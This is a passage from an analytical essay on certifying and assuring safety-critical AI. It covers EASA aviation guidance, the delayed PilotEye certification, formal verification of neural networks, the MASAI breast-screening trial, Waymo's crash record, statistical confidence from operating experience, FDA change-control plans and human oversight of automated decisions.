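The data must also be representative, with examples in roughly the proportions that pilots will meet. Suppose the camera misses 1% of powered aircraft and 10% of gliders. On test data with 2% gliders, it misses about 1.2% of all aircraft. In an Alpine valley where 40% of the traffic is gliders, it misses 4.6%. Daedalean addressed this by dividing the world into regions and collecting data on flights across Europe and the United States, from deserts to mountains, according to Bas Gouverneur, then its chief executive, in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025).

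EASA's guidance on training concentrates on offline supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples and then freeze it. They must document every step from raw data to finished model, so that an auditor can tell which data and settings produced which version. This record replaces the usual trail from requirement to line of code. It can show that a network came from approved data, but not what any particular parameter does. Developers who want credit for the training process must also qualify the training software. EASA prefers that they rely on that software as little as possible and base their case on the frozen model.

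Freezing the network is useful because the same picture then always gives the same answer. But nobody knows what a frozen network will do with a new picture until they show it one. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association, is therefore wrong to conclude from this repeatability that the system is always predictable.

The generalisation check addresses this. The developers test the frozen model on data they have held back, and EASA asks them to put a limit on how badly it could perform on new inputs. In the simplest statistical bound, if a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so 100,000 pictures would give a limit of 3 in 100,000. But successive video frames are nearly identical, so if the 100,000 pictures were frames from 200 encounters, the evidence would be closer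 to 200 independent tests, and the limit would rise to about 1.5%. Theorists can also derive bounds from the size and structure of the network, but for large networks these are often so loose that they don't rule out failure on every input. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes MLEAP, a two-year research project in which Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and a company called Numalis looked for concrete ways to meet the learning assurance objectives.

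Robustness tests disturb the inputs with noise, glare or dirt. Gouverneur said that each camera keeps working even with insects splattered on part of the lens. A robustness test has to quantify such a claim by measuring how much of the lens is covered and how many more aircraft the system misses as a result.

Then the model has to move from a laboratory computer to a much smaller processor on the aircraft. Engineers may round the model's numbers to fewer digits to make it fit, and if a distant aircraft covers only a few pixels, that rounding could determine whether the system detects it. EASA requires developers to document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers must check this on the assembled system, because testing the software and hardware separately cannot establish it. If the manufacturer later changes the processor,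 the earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

Once the aircraft is in service, recorded data should let the operator watch for declining performance and should help investigators after an incident. In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking every applicant how it will detect data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

EASA also wants explanations of how the model reaches its results, detailed for auditors and brief enough for pilots to use. Where nobody can fully understand how the model works, it expects additional safety measures. These could well include a guard, so a designer can use both approaches within EASA's framework.

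### Levels of AI and the state of the rules

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 0, a system gathers and analyses information with no link to any decision. At Level 1, it assists a person, who still decides. At Level 2, it takes decisions or actions while a person oversees it. At Level 3, it works with little or no human intervention during operation.

These levels are separate from aviation's levels A to E, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. The traffic camera belongs in Level 1 because it only informs the pilot, and its makers are seeking approval at level C. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it classifies a system by its authority and also considers the system's effect on safety when adjusting the assurance it demands.

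For now, EASA will not accept learned components at level A or B. It also requires developers to apply the full rigour of a component's assigned level, even when the component is a small part of a larger system.

Most of this framework is still in draft. EASA published the current guidance, Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI, in March 2024, but said in the foreword that it was not yet definitive. In the meantime, EASA can apply the objectives to individual projects. Binding rules have to come through Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs), drafts that EASA releases for public comment. The first on AI, NPA 2025-07, responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to EASA. The industry standard, ED-324, is meant to supply the detailed method.

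| Document | What it covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | General requirements on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, for Levels 1 and 2 | Out since 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still outstanding on 10 September |
| Second proposal | How the general requirements apply in each area of aviation | Planned for 2026, still to come on 10 September |
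| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance on Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) | Out since 3 June 2026. Comments closed on 12 August |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Development and assurance of learned components up to level C | Unpublished draft in late October 2026, with a target of 31 December |

The dates for the two proposals' progress come from Ryan. The August deadline comes from EASA's (2026) notice releasing Proposed Issue 03, which is the last Concept Paper EASA currently plans.

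ED-324 has been delayed twice from its June target. In April, EUROCAE (2026) postponed publication to the third quarter, although it reported that the group had worked intensively through the objections raised in consultation. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists a target of 31 December. A companion report on human factors has been delayed from the second quarter to the same date, and the worked use cases that would show developers how to apply the standard are not due until June 2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA was already worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its rules.

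### The first product in line

PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne, uses a camera to find aircraft, gliders, birds and balloons that may carry no transmitter, and alerts the pilot. Pilots often fail to see each other in time, and PilotEye's neural network can detect an object only a few pixels across.

Daedalean applied for approval in December 2021. The following April, the FAA and EASA each issued a formal paper on the questions the application raised. In *Robust & Safe*, its roadmap from about that time, Daedalean planned for certification at level C in 2023 and envisaged level B a year later for a system that would land the aircraft by itself in an emergency.

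Certification fell behind schedule. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (June 2025), an admiring article in the trade press, reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits and that the company expected its certificate by the end of the year. A helicopter version was also going through certification. AOPA's article that October reported that the third audit had begun over the summer, but PilotEye was still uncertified nearly four years after the application.

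In January 2026, the defence manufacturer Destinus (2026) announced that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. It said the civil work would continue, but most of the applications it listed were military, including interceptors and cruise missiles. It also put Gouverneur in charge of military programmes. Destinus called Daedalean's technology "certified" in the announcement but did not name a certificate. No regulator appears to have announced one since, so PilotEye is probably still uncertified.

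Neither company has fully explained the delay. Avidyne's founder told Aerospace Testing International early on that the system's novelty put the date at risk. Gouverneur told AOPA that the project was the first to try the new concepts in practice, and that the two regulators were following each other's progress to make sure they agreed. No published standard defined how much evidence was enough, and in August 2025 the company was still flying to collect data. The takeover may have drawn attention away from civil certification, though the product was already two years late by then.

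A more modest project has made more progress. Collins Aerospace built a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of a slow conventional calculation. The company deliberately chose level D, since the pilot can ignore the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company and the FAA have agreed in writing on how to show compliance. An agreed method is still not a product in service, but PilotEye's developers had no equally easy way to reach such an agreement.

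The lower level helped Collins, and the task very probably did too. The old calculation gives the right altitude for any set of inputs, whereas no calculation can establish whether a picture of the sky contains a glider. Engineers can therefore produce as many correctly labelled examples as they like and check the network wherever they choose.

### What a proof about a network can establish

Tests check only a sample of a component's inputs, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to determine whether a property holds for every input in a region. This is now routine for some neural networks.

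Many networks consist of simple units that add up their weighted inputs and pass on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. A "sum" unit computes *a* + *b*, a "difference" unit computes *a* − *b*, and the output is the sum unit's result minus the difference unit's. Can the output ever be negative?

A quick method tracks only the range of each unit. The sum unit gives something between 0 and 2 and the difference unit something between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −1 and 2. That leaves the question open. A more careful method splits the problem into cases:

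- If *a* is at least *b*, the difference unit passes on *a* − *b*. The output is (*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = 2*b*, which is never negative.
- If *a* is less than *b*, the difference unit passes on zero. The output is *a* + *b*, which is never negative either.

Checking two cases was enough to answer the question for infinitely many inputs, but the number of cases can double with every unit. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools therefore use the quick method to rule out as many cases as possible and split into cases only when necessary.

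The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version of its logic was a table of scores that took up about 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's computer. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and together the networks take up a few megabytes. Each has 300 units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

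In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues, then at Stanford, published a verification tool called Reluplex and tried it on these networks. They checked, for example, that the network advises a strong right turn if an intruder is close and approaching from the left. The tool proved several such properties, found inputs that violated others, and sometimes ran out of time. The networks were research prototypes, whereas the equipment standard for ACAS Xu, which EUROCAE published in December 2020, stores the system's logic in tables. In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed replacing most of the tables with networks and falling back on stored parts of the tables where the networks might be wrong.

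Verification tools have improved greatly since Reluplex, which could take hours to answer a single question. In VNN-COMP, a yearly competition, the best tools now answer the standard ACAS Xu questions within a couple of minutes each. By 2025 the competition's benchmarks also included image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted in training.

The questions about those larger networks are much narrower, though. A typical question is whether any tiny change in pixel brightness could alter the network's answer for one particular picture. A proof that none can is useful evidence of robustness, but it covers only that picture. The five inputs to an ACAS Xu network have physical meanings, so an engineer can describe "close and approaching from the left" as a set of ranges, but nobody can describe "contains a glider" that way for a million pixels. Without such a description,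 a tool cannot check whether the camera will find every glider.

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, too. If the aircraft's processor rounds differently, developers need further evidence that the result still holds.

### Whether the evidence limits the risk

A developer could meet every objective for learning assurance and still not know how often the component will fail, because most of the evidence describes how it was built. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft of ED-324 concentrates on the development process at the expense of the deployed model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for the trained model and show that the deployed system meets them. These requirements would cover the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, and how far an output moves when an input changes slightly.

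Defenders can reply that conventional software has the same gap, since meeting the DO-178C objectives does not establish a failure rate either. The logic is fair, but DO-178C and its predecessors have been used in aircraft for decades, with the good record on verification that Bloomfield and Rushby point to. Learning assurance has no comparable service record. Its supporters are arguing by analogy, and only experience can show whether rigour with data provides as much safety as rigour with code.

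A better argument for certifying a learned component is that developers can measure its errors directly. SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. On this view, a camera that misses one aircraft in fifty is correct if its requirements allow one in forty, and the regulator can debate a specific error rate.

Level C, the highest level that ED-324 will allow, corresponds to about one dangerous failure in a million hours on the rough scale that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. Showing that by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or 30 years for a hundred test aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year. So even at this level, most of the confidence still has to come from the process.

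The limit to level C is part of the defence. When PilotEye misses a glider, the pilot is no worse off than in an aircraft without the camera, provided the pilot is still looking out of the window. That argument works for a system that adds to what pilots already do, but it would not have covered the emergency landing system on Daedalean's roadmap, where a wrong output could crash the aircraft.

Formal proof avoids the problem of sampling, but someone still has to choose which property to prove. Even if an ACAS Xu network provably advises a strong right turn whenever an intruder closes from the left, that turn may be wrong if a hill or a third aircraft is on the right. The proof also assumes that the sensors have reported the intruder's position correctly. Similarly, proving that the 737 MAX software met its requirements would not have prevented the accidents.

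Defenders answer that no verification method has ever checked whether its own requirements are right. Engineers do that separately, and the new standard keeps both the usual hazard assessment and a step for validating the learned component's requirements. Defenders can add that when a proof fails, the tool often produces an input that violates the property. Engineers can then decide whether the network or the property is wrong, which sometimes improves the requirements too.

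This is a good answer for ACAS Xu or Collins's cruising altitudes, where engineers can compare the network with a calculation they already trust. It is much weaker for the camera, because the data are part of the requirement. To validate that requirement, somebody has to judge whether a set of pictures represents the sky well enough, and the main way to check is to collect more pictures. The case for certifying the component is therefore weakest in perception, where guards also work least well.

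## The case for judging AI by its record in trials and service

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although nobody has fully worked out how it helps. They use it because patients who took it in trials did better than patients who did not. Supporters of judging AI by its record want to decide whether to use it in the same way, by comparing outcomes with and without it. The idea is most attractive for perception tasks such as cancer screening, where nobody can define a tumour in terms of pixels but a screening programme can count the tumours it missed.

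The evidence can come from trials, in which researchers assign people to the AI or to usual practice, or from service, in which people count the failures of AI that is already in use. Good examples are a Swedish breast-screening trial and the record of Waymo's driverless taxis.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software first gave each scan a risk score. According to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial, this score determined whether one radiologist or two read the scan. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial tested the software and the radiologists together.

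Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard mammography screening. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Doctors put so much weight on trials of this kind because random assignment makes the two groups alike in age, health and everything else, apart from chance differences.

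The main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and which come to light before the next round or within two years of the last one. Counting the cancers found in each group would not have been enough to compare the groups, because software can find more tumours by picking up slow-growing ones that would never have caused trouble. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the comparison in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026. In the table below, sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

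| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In earlier results from the same trial, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and the number of cancers detected rose by 29% (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

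The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20% over the standard method. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed narrowly. The data are consistent with a 35% reduction in interval cancers, but also with an 18% increase, which would mean about one extra missed cancer for every 3,000 women screened. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. These results give a health service that is short of radiologists good reason to adopt the method.

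There is less reason to assume that other software, or the same software in another country, would do as well. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results. Medical AI does not always perform as well in new settings. Epic's sepsis warning model, for example, performed much worse in an outside hospital's test than its maker had reported.

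### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Nobody assigns trips at random to Waymo or to a human driver, so researchers compare the company's crash rate with that of people driving in the same places. The result depends on how well they match the two sets of driving.

The latest comparison in a peer-reviewed journal comes from Waymo's own safety research. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Its human baseline uses police crash records and state mileage figures, matched to the vehicle types, road types and locations in Waymo's service. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, suspected serious injuries or airbag deployments. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions was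 96% lower than the human baseline, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Injury crashes of any severity were down by 82%.

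*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the best independent check. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read the companies' crash reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, though it had driven few miles there.

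Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is well below the human rate under either of two very different estimates of the latter. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71, more than five times as high. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland. Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its taxis drive most and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. Anyone who quotes a percentage difference between Waymo and human drivers should therefore specify the human baseline.

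The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating that average does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo points to an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which it had 90% fewer bodily injury claims even when the baseline included only recent car models. No such comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

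Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect for driverless cars from all companies. Someone was injured in 28% of their crashes, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 44%, so empty seats explain about 42% of the gap with human drivers. They cannot explain the drop in airbag deployments, which is also about 82% in Waymo's figures, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

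The published comparisons leave out freeways and snowy streets, and they cover only one company. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that American companies must report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate for Waymo's competitors.

### How much experience a rare failure takes

Waymo's cars have had enough injury crashes for statistical analysis. Deaths are much rarer, and safety standards mostly concern events that nobody should ever see.

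If a machine fails at random, at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is *e*^(−*rn*). At a rate of 3/*n*, that chance is about 5%, so after *n* hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. The 3/*n* bound from testing a model on held-back data therefore also holds for hours of operation.

An aircraft maker who wanted to show a rate below one failure per billion flight hours this way would need three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log those hours. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and it must run more than 50% longer.

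Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, calculated that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. Strigini (2021) translates this into 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour for 12.5 years. Showing that a car is ten times safer than human drivers would take 2.75 billion miles. Showing that it is a hundred times safer would take 27.5 billion, or more than a century of driving at 5 million miles a week.

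Even if nobody had died in any crash involving its cars, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the distance needed to show that it matches the national average for deaths. The company says its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries. The IIHS study found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. At that rate, they would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, with about a one in three chance of having none.

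Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but the usual ratio between the two comes from human crashes, and driverless cars have a different mix of crashes. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes, and those in which one vehicle turns across another's path, make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. If driverless cars crash in unfamiliar ways, the usual ratio may not apply to them.

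A randomised trial has the same weakness. Suppose a hospital group tests the AI-controlled morphine pump on 5,000 patients and the usual pump on another 5,000, and records 50 serious dosing errors with the AI pump and 100 with the usual one. Suppose the AI also gives a fatal overdose to one patient in 20,000, when an unusual combination of readings occurs. There is a 78% chance that none of the 5,000 patients on the AI pump will receive such an overdose, so the trial will most likely report a large benefit and no deaths. If the pump then treats two million patients a year, it will prevent about 20,000 serious errors and kill about 100 patients each year.

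Some people would accept that exchange, but no one would have known from the trial that they were making it. Because the hospitals share the software, many of the deaths could also come in the same week, whereas a trial's statistics usually treat patients' outcomes as independent. MASAI is much larger than this imaginary trial, but even if a disastrous fault had never appeared among the 53,043 women in its AI group, the 95% upper bound on the fault's rate would be about one in 18,000.

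These calculations also assume good records and a future that resembles the past. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the tests must be a fair sample of real use, and that somebody must judge correctly whether each test succeeded. Success is hard to judge when the system is a safety monitor that can stop a car. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, braking may still have been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

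Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, prove that an assessor using an operating log that leaves out detail can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even while trying to be cautious. In their example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, braking needlessly twice and failing to brake twice. A coarser log might record only that there were four errors. An operator who wants credit for its record therefore has to keep detailed logs from the start.

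### Starting from prior confidence

By the time a car reaches the road, its makers have usually simulated it, reviewed its design and perhaps fitted a guard. The figure of 275 million miles is calculated without considering this earlier work.

In Bayesian statistics, the assessor states how likely various failure rates seem before the test, then adjusts those probabilities using the results. The usual difficulty is that the method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for such a detailed opinion. When failures are rare or absent, the details the assessor invents can determine the answer.

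Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by requiring the assessor to specify much less. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor mainly states a degree of confidence that the car has met its engineering goal, for instance 90% confidence that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Many detailed opinions are compatible with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

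Suppose 100 car designs reached the road with equally good evidence behind them, and 90 have met the goal. The least favourable assumption about the other ten is that they are only just worse than human drivers, because fatal crashes would soon expose a much worse design. If each design is driven for 69 million miles, nearly all the good ones and about half of the bad ones will have no deaths. Of the roughly 94 designs with clean records, 89, or 95%, are good. An assessor who sees such a record can therefore be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

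The saving depends entirely on the starting point. Zhao and colleagues give the first and third figures below, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Confidence before driving that the car meets its goal | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with little confidence needs more test driving than RAND's calculation requires, while one who starts at 95% needs none, so it matters where the starting confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems with similar evidence were free of safety faults. They expect much of the confidence to come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify in the ordinary way. A short test drive can therefore replace a long one only if someone has already built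 safety subsystems or assured the component. Assessors have little history to draw on for a learned component on its own.

Strong prior confidence can also increase the amount of driving required after a failure. Suppose the claim is that the car causes fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles, and there has been one death. A standard Bayesian calculation that initially treats all failure rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles of driving to support the claim. The conservative method, starting from 90% confidence, requires 3.88 billion. A car a hundred times safer than human drivers would be expected to go about nine billion miles between deaths, so an early death suggests that the car may be one of the ten bad designs.

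No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, either. If the assessor has reason to believe only that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, a perfect record will never justify claiming it is a thousand times safer.

### Widening use in stages

An operator can also set a lower requirement at first. A new aircraft type needs its billion hours of safety over its whole life, but only a few aircraft will fly in the first year. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, then *n* hours without a failure make it likely that the next 10*n* will also be failure-free. Without that prior confidence, the chance of another *n* failure-free hours is only about 50–50.

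If the first year of service totals 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing are therefore enough, and ten copies of the system can complete them in six weeks. If the first year goes well, its 100,000 hours support a million more, and so on, in a process called bootstrapping.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation before the chance of an accident exceeds the regulator's limit. Each accident-free day pushes the horizon further away, but a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If the horizon is a million hours away, 100 cars running ten hours a day will reach it in 1,000 days, and 1,000 cars will reach it in 100 days. A regulator can use the horizon to decide how fast the fleet may grow.

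The method suits some machines much better than others. Bishop and colleagues contrast a self-driving truck that does a simple job in the protected setting of an open-cast mine with a car that a manufacturer sells to millions of people to drive anywhere. The truck's past performance is a fair guide to its future performance, but the car's is a weaker one because the car keeps encountering new roads and its maker is under pressure to expand quickly.

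Philip Koopman, an American engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, objects that early users carry more of the risk. For example, if the regulator accepts a 5% chance of an accident in each stage, that is one accident in two million hours for a first stage of 100,000 hours, and one in 20 million for a second stage of a million hours. The first passengers face ten times the estimated hourly risk of later passengers, who benefit from what the earlier journeys revealed.

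Bloomfield and Rushby agree but consider this ethically sound because the risk is acceptable at every stage. They appeal to a British principle that a risk must be tolerable to begin with, and that those responsible must then reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Koopman rejects bootstrapping that rests on tests and experience alone, but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand.

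This reply narrows the disagreement, but it depends entirely on the prior confidence. If the car has not improved between the two stages, its true failure rate is the same for everyone, and only the estimate has changed. The first passengers are then safe enough if the prior confidence is sound, although they can be less sure of it than later passengers. If it is unsound, they may be harmed before anyone discovers the error. The reply also suits passengers better than pedestrians, who never chose to take part. The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is safe enough before it comes into broad use, instead of leaving accidents to reveal that it is not. Bootstrapping can meet that demand only if the first stage is small and has evidence of its own.

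The case for judging a system by its record also depends on what happens after a failure. Airlines must report incidents promptly, investigators look for the cause, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. But a repair changes the system, and the existing record covers only the version before the repair.

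### When the software changes

Unlike lithium, which is the same substance it was in 1950, AI software may change every few weeks. MASAI's main result appeared three years after the last woman joined the trial, and a hospital that buys screening software today will probably get a newer version than the one tested. Waymo pools the mileage from all its software releases because separating it by release would leave too few miles for firm conclusions about any one of them. The total is a good guide to how the company's cars have performed, but a less direct guide to the newest version.

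Waymo has the best public record of any company, but it does not treat that record as sufficient grounds for letting a new version drive. It approves each release through a separate safety case, then uses the crash record to check that the process works.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of a vehicle's record still counts after an update. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it matches human drivers. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, far more than A needed. This is because the assessment of A started with strong evidence about its design, while the assessment of B starts with only the belief that it is probably no worse than A. An assessor with direct evidence about B's design might do better to assess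 B without relying on A's record.

The same calculation applies to a car that moves to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting. With no earlier experience, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the required failure rate is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, after which more experience in the old setting hardly helps.

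In most regulated industries, a manufacturer that changes a safety-critical system must test it again and get it recertified. This works for a machine that changes every few years, but it discourages frequent improvements to AI, including repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this problem with predetermined change control plans. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve these plans, and two years later the FDA issued its final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices.

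The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed method. Any other significant change still needs a new review.

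A maker of breast screening software might, for example, plan to retrain its model for a new brand of scanner. It could commit to testing each new version on 10,000 scans that its developers have never seen, 1,000 of them with cancer, and to releasing it only if sensitivity falls by no more than a stated amount. The regulator judges the test before anyone knows the result, so the maker cannot pick whichever measure makes the new version look best.

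In Zhao and colleagues' terms, passing such a test raises confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, but how much depends on the kind of failure. With 1,000 cancers, the manufacturer can measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points, so a serious loss of accuracy would show up. A new fault that affects one scan in 20,000 would probably go undetected, because there is a 61% chance that none of the 10,000 test scans would trigger it. A change control plan can therefore maintain a device's average performance from one version to the next, but it gives much less protection against a rare failure introduced by the update.

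## The case for keeping a person responsible for each decision

Supporters of human oversight want a person to make or supervise every decision that could kill someone, and to answer for it afterwards. They argue that a person may catch errors that no safeguard was designed for. For example, a rare fault in updated screening software can get through its maker's tests, but a radiologist who opens an affected scan may still see the tumour that the software missed.

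The best-known example in favour of keeping a person responsible for each decision is Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre in September 1983 when satellites reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, because the satellite system was new, ground radar showed nothing, and it made no sense to start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. The warning system had no information about how a nuclear war would probably begin, but Petrov could reason about it. Useful context is usually more ordinary. For example, a nurse at the bedside can see that the weight on a patient's record must be wrong.

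A person can also be held accountable in a way that a model cannot. A doctor who prescribes a reckless dose can lose their licence, an officer who orders an unlawful attack can face a court martial, and both know this before they act. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers human judgment essential to complying with the law of war.

People can also refuse to take part, so a government that needs thousands of soldiers to carry out an attack has to consider that some of them may say no. Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Ruben Gallego, another Democratic senator, told the same outlet that killing becomes easier once AI takes people out of the decision, and that going to war then does too.

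These are good reasons to want a person involved. But Petrov's success is weak evidence of how often people catch a machine's mistakes, and experiments on automation bias are less encouraging. Much also depends on what the person's job is.

### Approving an action and watching for trouble

A person is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until they approve, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can step in. EASA's Levels 1 and 2 make a similar distinction for aircraft. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, perhaps because they are busy or asleep. For example, if a model calculates a new rate for a morphine pump and the nurse is too distracted to respond, the pump stays at its old rate if the nurse is in the loop but switches to the model's new rate if the nurse is on the loop.

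Approval takes a lot of time. If the model proposes a new rate every five minutes for each of a nurse's eight patients, the nurse must review 1,152 proposals in a 12-hour shift. At 20 seconds each, that takes 6.4 hours, so the hospital must either hire more nurses or accept that nurses will approve proposals without reading them.

Monitoring takes less time but catches fewer errors. Suppose a nurse checks each bed once an hour, and a wrong dose takes 15 minutes to slow a patient's breathing dangerously. If errors happen at random moments, the nurse will arrive in time for only one in four, even if they recognize every error when they reach the bed. A breathing alarm would help the nurse arrive in time more often, but the hospital would then be relying on the alarm, rather than the nurse, to notice the problem.

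Weapons can leave a person much less time to decide. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second reaches a ship 67 seconds after appearing on radar 20 kilometres away. If ten arrive together, the crew has less than seven seconds for each. Approval therefore suits decisions that are infrequent and can wait, such as whether to attack a building. Monitoring suits frequent actions whose harm develops slowly enough for someone to stop it.

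### American rules for autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "human in the loop".

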